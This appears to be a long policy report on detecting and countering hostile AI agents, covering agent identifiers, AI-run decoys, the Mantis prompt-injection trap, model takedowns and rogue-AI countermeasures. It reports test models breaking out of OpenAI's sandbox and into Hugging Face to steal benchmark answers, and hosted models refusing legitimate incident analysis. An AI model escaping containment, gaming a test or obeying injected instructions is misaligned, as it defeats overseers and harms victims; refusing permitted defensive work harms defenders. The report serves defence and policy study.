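An agent identifier is a digital credential that an agent presents with its requests. The issuer signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The credential contains a lasting number for the agent and details such as its model, operator and permissions. A registry records which credentials are valid and can revoke them, so whoever controls the registry has considerable power.

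Suppose a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. The insurer checks the signature and the registry, then logs what the agent does. If the agent starts asking for patients' old insurance records, which its credential doesn't cover, the insurer can block it and contact the hospital. The hospital may then find that somebody has hijacked the agent with a malicious prompt.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or subsidise agent identifiers in critical infrastructure. They would start with health care and finance, where companies are beginning to use agents and regulators already set security rules. One obstacle is that identifiers come in dozens of incompatible formats. Some, such as Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identify the organisation behind an agent but don't distinguish between that organisation's agents.

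Identifiers work best for tracking approved agents that somebody has hijacked or misused. A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home has no reason to register it, and the IAPS report states that agents on attacker-hosted models "will be unidentified in most cases". A missing identifier is therefore a clue, but its value depends on how many harmless agents have identifiers.

Suppose 1,000 agents contact a bank, and ten of them are hostile and have no identifier. If 20 percent of the harmless agents carry identifiers, 802 agents are unidentified, and about one in 80 of those is hostile. If 95 percent of the harmless agents carry them, only about 60 are unidentified, and about one in six of those is hostile. The bank could reasonably watch those 60 more closely or limit how fast they can send requests, but blocking them all would mostly affect harmless users. Attackers may also steal credentials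 or keep changing them. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser can look like a person, who needs no identifier.

### Sorting alerts with AI

More detectors produce more alerts, and security teams already can't keep up. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 percent unreviewed. In some workplaces, up to 99 percent of alerts are false alarms.

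Conventional software handles alerts by fixed rules, such as isolating any machine that contains a known virus. A language model can handle less clear-cut cases. If an employee's account logs in at 3 a.m., for example, the model might check whether the employee is travelling, what the account did next and whether other machines show similar activity. It then ranks the alert and explains its reasoning to an analyst. This part of the plan depends more on a capable AI than the other three do.

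Early results are encouraging. Experimental agents have roughly halved the number of alerts that people must review, and in a controlled test, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45 to 61 percent faster. The average team in the earlier study reviewed about 1,480 alerts a day, so halving its alerts to 2,242 would still leave more than it could handle. If each review also took 45 percent less time, the team could review about 2,700 a day, enough to cover them all. This estimate assumes that attacks don't increase and that the gains carry over to ordinary workplaces, where independent tests remain scarce.

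An AI that sorts alerts can also wrongly dismiss a real threat, and then no person may ever see the alert. An attacker could plant text in a log to cause this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend extending the AI's authority gradually. In one simulated exercise, analysts checked everything the AI produced at first and let it handle routine cases alone only after it had proved reliable.

### What AI-run decoys cost

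A honeypot inside a company's network has no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it deserves attention. Its false positive rate for intrusion is very low, but an alert doesn't show whether the intruder is a person, a script or an AI. A company can also place decoys where its approved agents have no reason to go, to detect any that exceed their permissions. Agents can learn to recognise decoys, so defenders have to keep improving them.

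A decoy with fixed replies takes few resources to run but can't sustain a long interaction. A real server can sustain one, but an intruder might take it over and use it to attack other machines. A language model is a compromise, because it can generate a server's replies without giving the intruder access to a real system.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) measured the cost of using AI-run decoys against AI attackers. Five inexpensive models imitated 16 web applications while four AI agents tried to break in. The AI-run decoys received an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for decoys with fixed replies, so they gave defenders more to study. On average, the attacking agent cost 3.5 times as much to run as the decoy. But when the attacker used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap and efficient model, in the researchers' own simple harness, decoys running on Gemini or Claude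 models cost more than the attack.

The decoys' main technical weakness was that they replied slowly. Their median reply times ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, although a different model on local hardware cut this to 0.6 seconds. These delays also raise doubts about Palisade's speed test. The decoys' replies were longer than a typical command, but an attacking agent that uses a similar model might well take more than 1.7 seconds and so look like a person.

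The cost comparison assumes that the visitor is an AI agent, but most visitors on the public internet are simple scripts. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) considers AI simulation too expensive for that kind of traffic. If each reply cost a tenth of a cent, answering each of Palisade's 21 million attempts once would cost $21,000 and yield three confirmed agents. It would be cheaper to begin with fixed replies and use a model only when a visitor does something that scripts rarely do.

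### Sharing reports

One organisation may see only a small part of an attack, and each request it receives can look harmless. The IAPS report cites an experiment in which researchers split the task of writing malicious code between two models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus. They succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when they used either model alone.

Current public alerts about hostile agents often name a product without the version the attacker used, omit technical details that would help others recognise the attack, and appear long after it began. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose a standard format for these alerts. They also propose an international exchange where AI developers, cloud companies and others would pool evidence and coordinate their response.

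Such an exchange would work best when attackers use commercial services. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the evidence would have to come from victims, honeypot operators and the companies whose networks carried the attack.

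## Acting against an unsanctioned system once it is found

Once a defender has found a hostile agent or a dangerous model, the responses range from refusing its requests to attacking the computer it runs on. Each response in the table tends to affect more people than the one above it and to be harder to undo. Even a software fix is hard to take back once the software maker publishes it, because anyone who studies the update can learn what the weakness was.

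| Response | Who can do it | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the traffic | The target's owner or network provider | Suspicious requests | A customer can't get in until somebody lifts the block |
| Divert the agent into a decoy | The target's owner | Behaviour that honest visitors rarely show | A customer unknowingly uses a fake service |
| Remove a model or shut down a server | The hosting company, on request or under a court order | Logs linking the server to an attack, or proof of what the model is for | Unrelated customers go offline, or researchers lose a tool |
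| Repair the weakness | The target's owner or the software's maker | Proof of the weakness, but none about the attacker | A faulty update breaks a working service |
| Attack the machine | Police or armed forces with legal authority | Near-certainty about whose machine it is and what it is doing | Harm to an innocent party, prosecution or retaliation |

Under the cost rule described earlier, a block that expires after a few minutes needs little certainty. Longer blocks can shut out unrelated users, since many customers of a mobile network may share one address. A block also alerts the attacker, and an agent that starts getting errors can switch to another address. Diversion is meant to avoid alerting the attacker.

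### Sending the attacker to a copy

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, let the attack continue against an isolated copy of the application:

1. Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an intruder is likely to strike. A second agent designs lures, such as fake pages and false passwords.
2. A router, which is an ordinary program, labels a visitor "suspect" after typical attack code or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist.
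3. The router labels the visitor "confirmed" if they use a false password, open a fake page or send attack code to one of the predicted places.
4. From then on, the router sends all of that visitor's requests to the copy, which has its own storage and contains a fake secret.

The planning took 7 to 16 minutes per application and typically cost a little over $2. The defence then ran without any AI.

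The researchers tested it on web applications with real security flaws, without telling the attackers about the flaws. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker | Applications | Real one compromised, no defence | Real one compromised, with defence | Only the copy compromised |
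|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 defended applications in the second row had no valid run. Across both ARTEX tests, 30 applications were broken into without the defence and had a valid run with it. None of those 30 was broken into when defended, which is compatible with a true break-in rate of up to 11.6 percent.

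ARTEX's attacks often worked, but they hit the copy. It also reported planted secrets to its operator as genuine, even in some reports that correctly identified another item as a decoy.

The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in under half a minute. The lures mattered because the planning agent had often failed to predict where the real flaw was. An attacker that went straight to an unpredicted flaw could get in before the router identified the attacker. Tracking was also easy in the test because all the attacker's requests arrived through a single channel. On a public website, an attacker that changed its address would look like a new visitor, a weakness that blocking shares.

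The study didn't test having the router simply block the visitors it confirmed, so it can't show whether sending them to a copy protects the real application any better than an error message would.

Diverting a real customer could be worse than blocking one, because a diverted customer might not realize that anything is wrong and might place an order with a shop that doesn't exist. This router never moves anyone back to the real site. In 117 runs, it never confirmed a harmless program that followed the site's links as an attacker. By the rule of three, this shows only that the false positive rate is below about 2.6 percent. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 visitors a day would send about 260 of them to the copy. The harmless program also never logged in, searched or uploaded a file, which are the actions most likely to resemble an attack.

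### A decoy that grows during the attack

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the real application open to the attacking agent and tries to keep the agent busy elsewhere. It plants clues in places that intruders routinely check, such as comments in a page's code. The clues point to what looks like a maintenance login but leads to a simulated computer.

Suppose the agent asks to read a settings file that the simulation doesn't yet contain. A small language model writes one, with an invented database address and account. A conventional program checks that the file is consistent with everything the agent has already seen and then records the new facts. If the agent opens the file again, it finds the same account, and if it deletes the file, the file stays deleted.

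To train the small model, the researchers simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed several decoys, a simulated attacker reacted to each, and the researchers kept the decoy that best held the attacker's attention. This produced 24,807 examples.

Four models then attacked 15 applications, with three attempts at each. Without a defence, they broke into 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. Thirteen fixed traps made no difference. Cowrie, a decoy server with scripted replies, cut the number to 19, and HoneyLLMd, an earlier decoy that uses a commercial language model, cut it to 13. AgentSnare cut it to zero. The agents took half of their actions in its decoy, and they based 90 percent of their claims of success on evidence from it.

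Only 29 combinations were vulnerable without the defence, so zero break-ins suggests a rate below roughly 10 percent. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the same applications appear up to four times. Each agent was also limited to 200 actions, and one allowed more might eventually return to the real application. But Rouxii, an attacker built to recognise decoys, also broke into none of the 15 applications with the defence in place, compared with three without it.

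AgentSnare's record of facts seems to matter more than a powerful model. In a separate test, an attacker broke into six of 15 undefended applications. It broke into four when the commercial model GPT-6 Luna wrote the decoy's replies on its own, and one when the model used the record. The researchers' own model has only 4 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card. A defender doesn't seem to need the lead that the best closed models have over open ones, at least for this job.

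AgentSnare also needs less evidence than the router because it doesn't have to identify attackers. Ordinary visitors have no reason to look for the hidden login, and the application works normally for them.

### Planting instructions for the attacker

An earlier approach tried to take control of the attacking agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that used decoys with obvious flaws, such as a file server that anyone could enter. When an agent exploited the flaw, the decoy's reply included an instruction hidden from anyone looking at the screen.

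In its passive mode, Mantis led the agent into an endless series of pointless tasks with long replies, which wasted the agent operator's money. In its active mode, it got the agent to run a command that gave the defender control of the agent's machine. Mantis worked more than 95 percent of the time against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Those models are old, and developers have trained newer ones to resist instructions hidden in what they read. This protects approved agents from hijacking, but also protects criminals who use the same models. The fixed traps that failed in the AgentSnare study included injected instructions, some based on Mantis. The agents ignored them because they were unrelated to what the agents were trying to do at the time. That wasn't a full test of Mantis, which waits until an agent has exploited a decoy before sending the instruction.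 However, injected instructions also failed in the Shibboleth experiments described earlier. A defender can't count on the method working against a current agent.

### Asking a host to act

If an agent runs on a rented server, the company that owns the server can shut it down. A victim can send the company logs with addresses and times, which the company can compare with its own records. A shutdown protects the attacker's other targets too, but it doesn't delete copies of the model elsewhere.

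A library such as Hugging Face can remove the model itself. Its rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same creator was still there in November, as were other people's models advertised for attacks. One uploader said its version had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

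Enforcement has also been weak for images. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit by the nonprofit AI Forensics in which seven of Hugging Face's nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman on request. Only 3 percent of the audited tools had any moderation.

A label is weak evidence, because an uploader can change it in a minute. Testing how a model behaves would be better, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) calls this infeasible on a large scale. It counted 700,000 models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and allowed at least ten minutes to install each one. At that rate, installing them all would take at least 13 years on one machine, or about seven weeks on 100. This may be too much for a university team, but a large hosting company could manage it, especially if it tested only popular models. Deciding which results should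 lead to removal is harder, because a model that answers everything is useful to security researchers as well as criminals.

Removal also doesn't delete existing copies. ARTEX's author withdrew the program in October 2026 after people abused it, but Roh and colleagues could still run a copy they had saved. Some groups now deliberately save models using BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from each other instead of from a central server. One such site, LibreAGI, listed 33 models on 30 November 2026, including 23 that had been modified to remove their refusals. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that the site's members earn extra credit for sharing a model when only one copy exists. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links that "can never be taken down".

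That promise is advertising. All of LibreAGI's source pages were still on Hugging Face on 1 December, so its archive hadn't yet had to replace any of them. A torrent also stops working if nobody keeps sharing the file. But a few determined people are enough to keep a popular model available.

### Whether to ban dangerous weights

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the government to assess open models as it assesses closed ones and ban any that fail, though he calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". Most people get weights from a library such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, and American law can reach both. He compares banning dangerous models to gun control, which can improve public safety without disarming every criminal. Driving these models underground would make them unattractive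 to ordinary users, and cooperation with China could help with hosts abroad.

Opponents doubt that a ban would stop the people it targets. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". He also cited a developer's account of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fixing 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. If that account is right, a ban could take tools away from defenders.

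Some of the disagreement is about which users matter. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but he sees offering the stripped models to everyone as different. A ban could plausibly discourage people with little skill or patience. It might also hinder anyone who wants to run the largest models, which generally need rented servers, although cloud companies would have to find out what their customers are running. It would have much less effect on smaller models. LibreAGI's files average about 28 gigabytes, small enough to fit easily on an ordinary hard drive.

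MacCarthy's gun comparison is also weaker for files, because a person who shares a file still has it, unlike a person who gives away a gun. A ban before release would work better than one afterwards, because there would be no public copies to recall.

### Repairing the weakness

Repairing a flaw works against every attacker that needs it, whether a person, a sanctioned model or an altered one. That makes repair the safest response when nobody knows who is attacking. But the owner has to find the flaw and test the fix, and attacks by agents leave little time for this. Roh and colleagues report that some ARTEX intrusions gained high-level access within hours of first targeting a victim. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment described earlier showed.

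Diverting the agent to an isolated copy of the application could give the owner some of that time. If the agent breaks into the copy, the owner can study the recorded requests to find the flaw and then repair the real application.

### The hazards of striking back

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to take information from a computer without authorisation or to damage it deliberately by sending it code. Britain's Computer Misuse Act contains similar offences. Neither law makes an exception for victims who retaliate. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019, would have let American victims enter an attacker's computer under certain conditions, but it didn't pass. If the attacker's computer is abroad, another country's law may apply as well.

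Mantis's passive mode stays on the defender's system, so it carries much less legal risk than the active mode. Its creators tested both modes only in sandboxes and on machines set up for security practice. According to *Say Shibboleth*, methods that take over the attacker's machine can be considered a form of hacking back, so they aren't generally usable.

Police can ask a court for permission to act. In 2021, a court allowed the FBI to delete access tools that intruders had left on hundreds of American email servers. A judge reviewed that plan first, and there is no time for such a review when an automated defence strikes back within seconds.

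Even a legal strike could hit the wrong machine, because attackers often work through computers they have hijacked. Suppose an agent issues its commands from a clinic's compromised server and gets its decisions from a model running elsewhere. A trap like Mantis would give the defender control of the clinic's server. Wiping that server could destroy patient records and leave the model untouched.

The attacker may also be a sanctioned system. MacCarthy describes a security test in which an outside testing company's misconfiguration let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's internal systems. If the victim had struck back, it could have damaged a contractor's machines when a phone call would have been more useful. Identifying the model wouldn't have been enough to establish whether the attacker was sanctioned, since testers and thieves can use the same model.

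### What officials did when they didn't know who was attacking

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise run four times at RAND with different players. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, they didn't know who was responsible.

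Their plans depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a military build-up near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

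The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups then wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Some players suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

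An exercise like this shows what officials would want to know, but not which response would work. It was also easier than a real crisis might be, because the players learned the right answer after one simulated week.

### Digital vermin and hunter-killer AI

A month later, Vermeer (2025), one of the exercise's designers, examined possible counterattacks in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The paper considers three measures that the United States might take alone, quickly and with global reach against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics, or shutting down the internet would harm almost everybody. The third measure is to release AI tools that fight the rogue system on the computers it has taken over.

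"Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI can't. Vermeer lists what they would need:

- They must be able to break into computers and stay there. He thinks this is a reasonable assumption, because the rogue AI would already have shown that such skills exist. But it also requires that the rogue AI hasn't secured its machines against them.
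- They must change themselves fast enough to compete with an opponent that is trying to remove them. Vermeer considers this uncertain.
- Ideally, they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. The rogue AI might find the switch and use it, so he treats it as optional.

Without a kill switch, the vermin could keep consuming the world's computing power after the rogue AI was gone. Even if they worked as intended, they would slow down hospitals and banks whose machines they shared with the rogue AI.

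A "hunter-killer" AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It would need to be as good as the rogue AI at breaking into systems, able to defeat an opponent that adapts, and reliably under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because an AI that waits for permission could lose to one that doesn't. The hunter-killer might have more computing power, since it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from scattered devices. That might make up for its restrictions, if more computing power makes an AI better at this kind of fight.

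Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative. Nobody has built one, and he says most of the technical requirements can't yet be determined. They could escape control, have unintended effects or contain flaws the rogue AI could exploit. He concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, followed by planning with other countries before one begins.

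His pessimism applies to an extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre. These would be far more proportionate against an altered model on a criminal's rented server.

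## Deciding which systems are sanctioned, and whether this favours large firms

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI had been testing broke into Hugging Face, the public model library. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, those models refused much of the work, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The incident weakens the case for classifying AI systems as sanctioned or unsanctioned by who made them. The classification also affects who can compete, because the companies best placed to win approval often already lead the market.

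### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their full capabilities, it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied the environment with software packages, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

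Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The attack began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. From there the agent collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face discovered the attack through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Staff then used other AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agent had done.

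Hugging Face's staff first tried hosted commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff had to submit real attack commands to analyse the log, and the models' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

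Approval depends on the setting. OpenAI had approved its models for a test, but nobody had approved them to run on Hugging Face's servers, so they became unsanctioned there without any change to their weights. GLM-5.2 became sanctioned there when Hugging Face chose to use it. A register of approved model names would not have shown either change. A useful register would have to record which safeguards are switched on, what the model may do and where.

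One case can't show that open models are safer than closed ones. OpenAI had removed safeguards that its public products have, so the break-in is weak evidence of how those products behave. GLM-5.2 only had to read a log, a job in which a model can do little damage, and Hugging Face didn't report how accurate the model was compared with others. Hugging Face wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

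Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, goes further and concludes that open models make cyber defence easier and "thus increase safety". The incident supports the claim about defence much better than the claim about safety, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

A system can also lose approval for reasons unrelated to its users. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that somebody had bypassed Fable's hacking safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Fable was evidently available again by the time Hugging Face tried it, but a hospital that relied on Fable alone for its defences would have lost them in the meantime.

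### Costs that are the same for everyone

The simplest way for a sanctioning scheme to favour large firms is through fixed costs. If approval hypothetically cost $500,000 a year in testing, legal advice and record-keeping, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $5 million and 0.01 percent for one with $5 billion. Good evidence on the actual costs is scarce.

Testing can be cheap. Parikh's audit of 96 services cost $7.20. Supporting a false positive rate of 0.043 percent takes about 7,000 innocent texts. Running them would cost about $2,600 at the price Desai and colleagues reported for Pangram. Collecting suitable texts would cost more, but a public body could do that once and let every company use the same set.

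Staff and infrastructure are probably the larger burden. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) favours giving only vetted users access to the riskiest models, and acknowledges that such schemes need continuing investment and monitoring. A well-funded laboratory can sustain both, but a university group that publishes one model a year may decide not to publish it.

Regulators can scale some duties to a company's size. Under the EU's Code, for example, smaller providers can charge heavy users of their detectors. This helps when a duty is expensive, but not when a company would be unable to carry it out however much it spent.

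### Duties that assume the developer is still in control

De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that most rules written for closed models do not constrain open-weight ones, because the rules rely on control that developers give up when they publish the weights. This loss of control also makes it hard to trace an attack to a particular open model.

A law can still impose such duties, and De Gregorio thinks this "implicitly" favours closed models. His example is SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical risks. The developer of a closed model can answer a complaint by producing its logs and showing that it banned the offender, but the developer of an open model has no logs and cannot ban anyone.

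A developer who releases a model openly gives up the means of stopping misuse, and the law can fairly count that against the release. This justifies a stricter test before publication, but not a duty to monitor the model afterwards, which no open developer could fulfil. Both open and closed developers can test a model for hacking skill, report the results and withhold the model if the results are bad enough. De Gregorio wants controls of this kind, aimed at specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models, with some protection from liability for developers who follow good practice.

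An exemption for open models can also be too narrow or too broad. The EU's AI Act spares free and open-source models from many duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", but De Gregorio points out that its definition of open source is unclear. The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models don't qualify under a strict reading that requires public training data, while a loose reading could let a highly capable model escape scrutiny because its weights are online.

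The duty can entrench large firms in this way, depending on how legislators write it. The final EU Code only encourages developers to mark open weights, so its drafters moved away from that outcome.

### Who keeps the list of approved agents

A company that controls a widely used list of approved agents could shut out competitors even without a law. The main dispute is about Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks.

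Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth relies on signatures like those of the agent identifiers described earlier. Anyone can sign an agent's requests and publish the key for checking them, and the signature proves only that the holder of the secret key sent the request. Whether to let the agent in is a separate decision, for which Cloudflare keeps a list of "signed agents". According to Lee's *The age of agents*, operators apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and must comply with its policy. Website owners can then treat the listed agents as a group. The first four were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source Goose, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. All four came from Cloudflare's partners, though not all of these are large firms.

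Jordi Montes, a programmer who writes as Positive Blue, called the scheme "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and compared it to a border checkpoint. Ingram quotes him in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* and adds that Montes has built a service that lets agents make payments, so he has a commercial reason to want them admitted. Ingram still takes the objection seriously. He recalls that Cloudflare once withdrew its protection from KiwiFarms, a forum he describes as full of vicious trolls, and that Cloudflare's chief executive called his own decision "a dangerous one".

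In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) objects to the list's traffic requirement. He reports that an agent must reach a certain volume of traffic to be listed and is removed if it becomes inactive. A new agent can't build up traffic on sites that block unlisted agents, and without enough traffic it stays unlisted. Nemethi accepts that the threshold keeps the list reliable for paying customers, and he approves of the signatures. The website that published his article promotes its own verification scheme.

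People who don't sell agents have similar worries. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, accepts that AI bots can strain a website or knock it offline. But it objects to standards that would let sites admit only pre-approved bots, because researchers, archivists and start-ups might then have to pay or stay out. At a Montréal meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks the prices a site shows to anonymous shoppers. If the bot must identify itself, the site can show it different prices. Gillmor feared that the standards effort might become a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham, who had helped to start the work, saw a risk of concentration because a bot's reputation builds up over time (IETF, 2025).

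Cloudflare doesn't want to own the only list, so its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a registry that is a text file of web addresses where agents' keys are stored. Anyone can publish one, and a website can load several at once. A university could publish a list of research agents, and a news site could accept that list and ignore Cloudflare's. Amazon also plans to give individual customers of its agent service their own keys, so that a site could block one badly behaved agent and admit the rest.

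This answers much of the technical objection, but it doesn't determine what most websites will do. A busy shopkeeper will probably keep whatever list the security provider turns on by default. Large companies also still control the standard to some extent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft of how agents should describe themselves, was written by employees of Cloudflare and Amazon.

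*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes another approach, which lets a site limit automated traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. Schemes of this kind give each visitor a fixed number of digital tokens, one for each request, and hide which visitor received which token. This suits a site that mainly wants to avoid overload, but it is less useful to a bank that needs to know whose agent is moving money.

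Tokens need an issuer, however, which again raises the problem of control. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced plans to develop anonymous tokens with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. Security World Market's *Cloudflare partners with browser firms on privacy protocol for internet* reports that Mozilla said it had joined because floods of automated traffic were pushing sites towards paywalls and identity checks. A critic responded with *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026). Two months before the announcement, Cloudflare had itself suggested a good test, which was that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser and still reach the web. "If that property cannot hold, we should stop," it wrote, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026).

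Private control of AI-text detectors looks like a smaller problem at present, because a platform that dislikes one detector can switch to another, while an agent that Cloudflare leaves off its list can't change which company guards the websites it wants to visit. Pangram could raise its prices sharply, but Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models from several companies now do the same job, some for less than a tenth of the cost.

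### Who gets the strongest defensive models

Project Glasswing is the clearest case of a developer choosing who may defend themselves with its best model. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 and gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to launch partners including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

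Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that about 150 organisations in over 15 countries would join the first 50 or so. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 partners would be at most about one in a thousand of them.

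Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to prevent the most harm when places are limited, but it favours organisations that are already large. The main exception is open-source software, where a few volunteers may maintain very widely used code. The Linux Foundation, which is a launch partner and so not a neutral judge, welcomed the project in *Introducing Project Glasswing* because it said advanced security tools had previously been a luxury for organisations with big budgets.

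Some of the benefit also reaches outsiders. When a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the partner's competitors. But fixing a flaw in a partner's private systems protects only that partner and its customers. The partners' advantage may not last long, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

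OpenAI has tried to admit far more people. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a programme for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who meet fewer refusals once they prove their identity. Those who provide further proof that they are defenders can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wants clear, increasingly automated criteria, but it still writes those criteria itself. It also warns that access to the permissive models may come with limits for customers who don't want it to keep their data, which is a serious drawback for a company whose logs contain stolen passwords.

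Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. Earlier membership might not have helped much, since the refusals came from Anthropic's models. A defender who wants to be sure of help has to enrol with each developer separately before an attack.

General release doesn't solve the problem by itself. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with extra safeguards. Within about five weeks, those safeguards had reportedly failed to stop someone they should have stopped and had blocked a victim who needed help. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the Hugging Face incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. However, developers have a real reason to restrict access. Models can't yet distinguish defenders from attackers by their requests, so developers have to judge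 users by their identity, which is easier to check for large organisations.

### Distillation and the charge of illegitimacy

Established developers gain if governments and customers come to see rival models as illegitimate. The current argument over legitimacy is about whether Chinese developers built their models by distilling American ones.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling the practice the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests.

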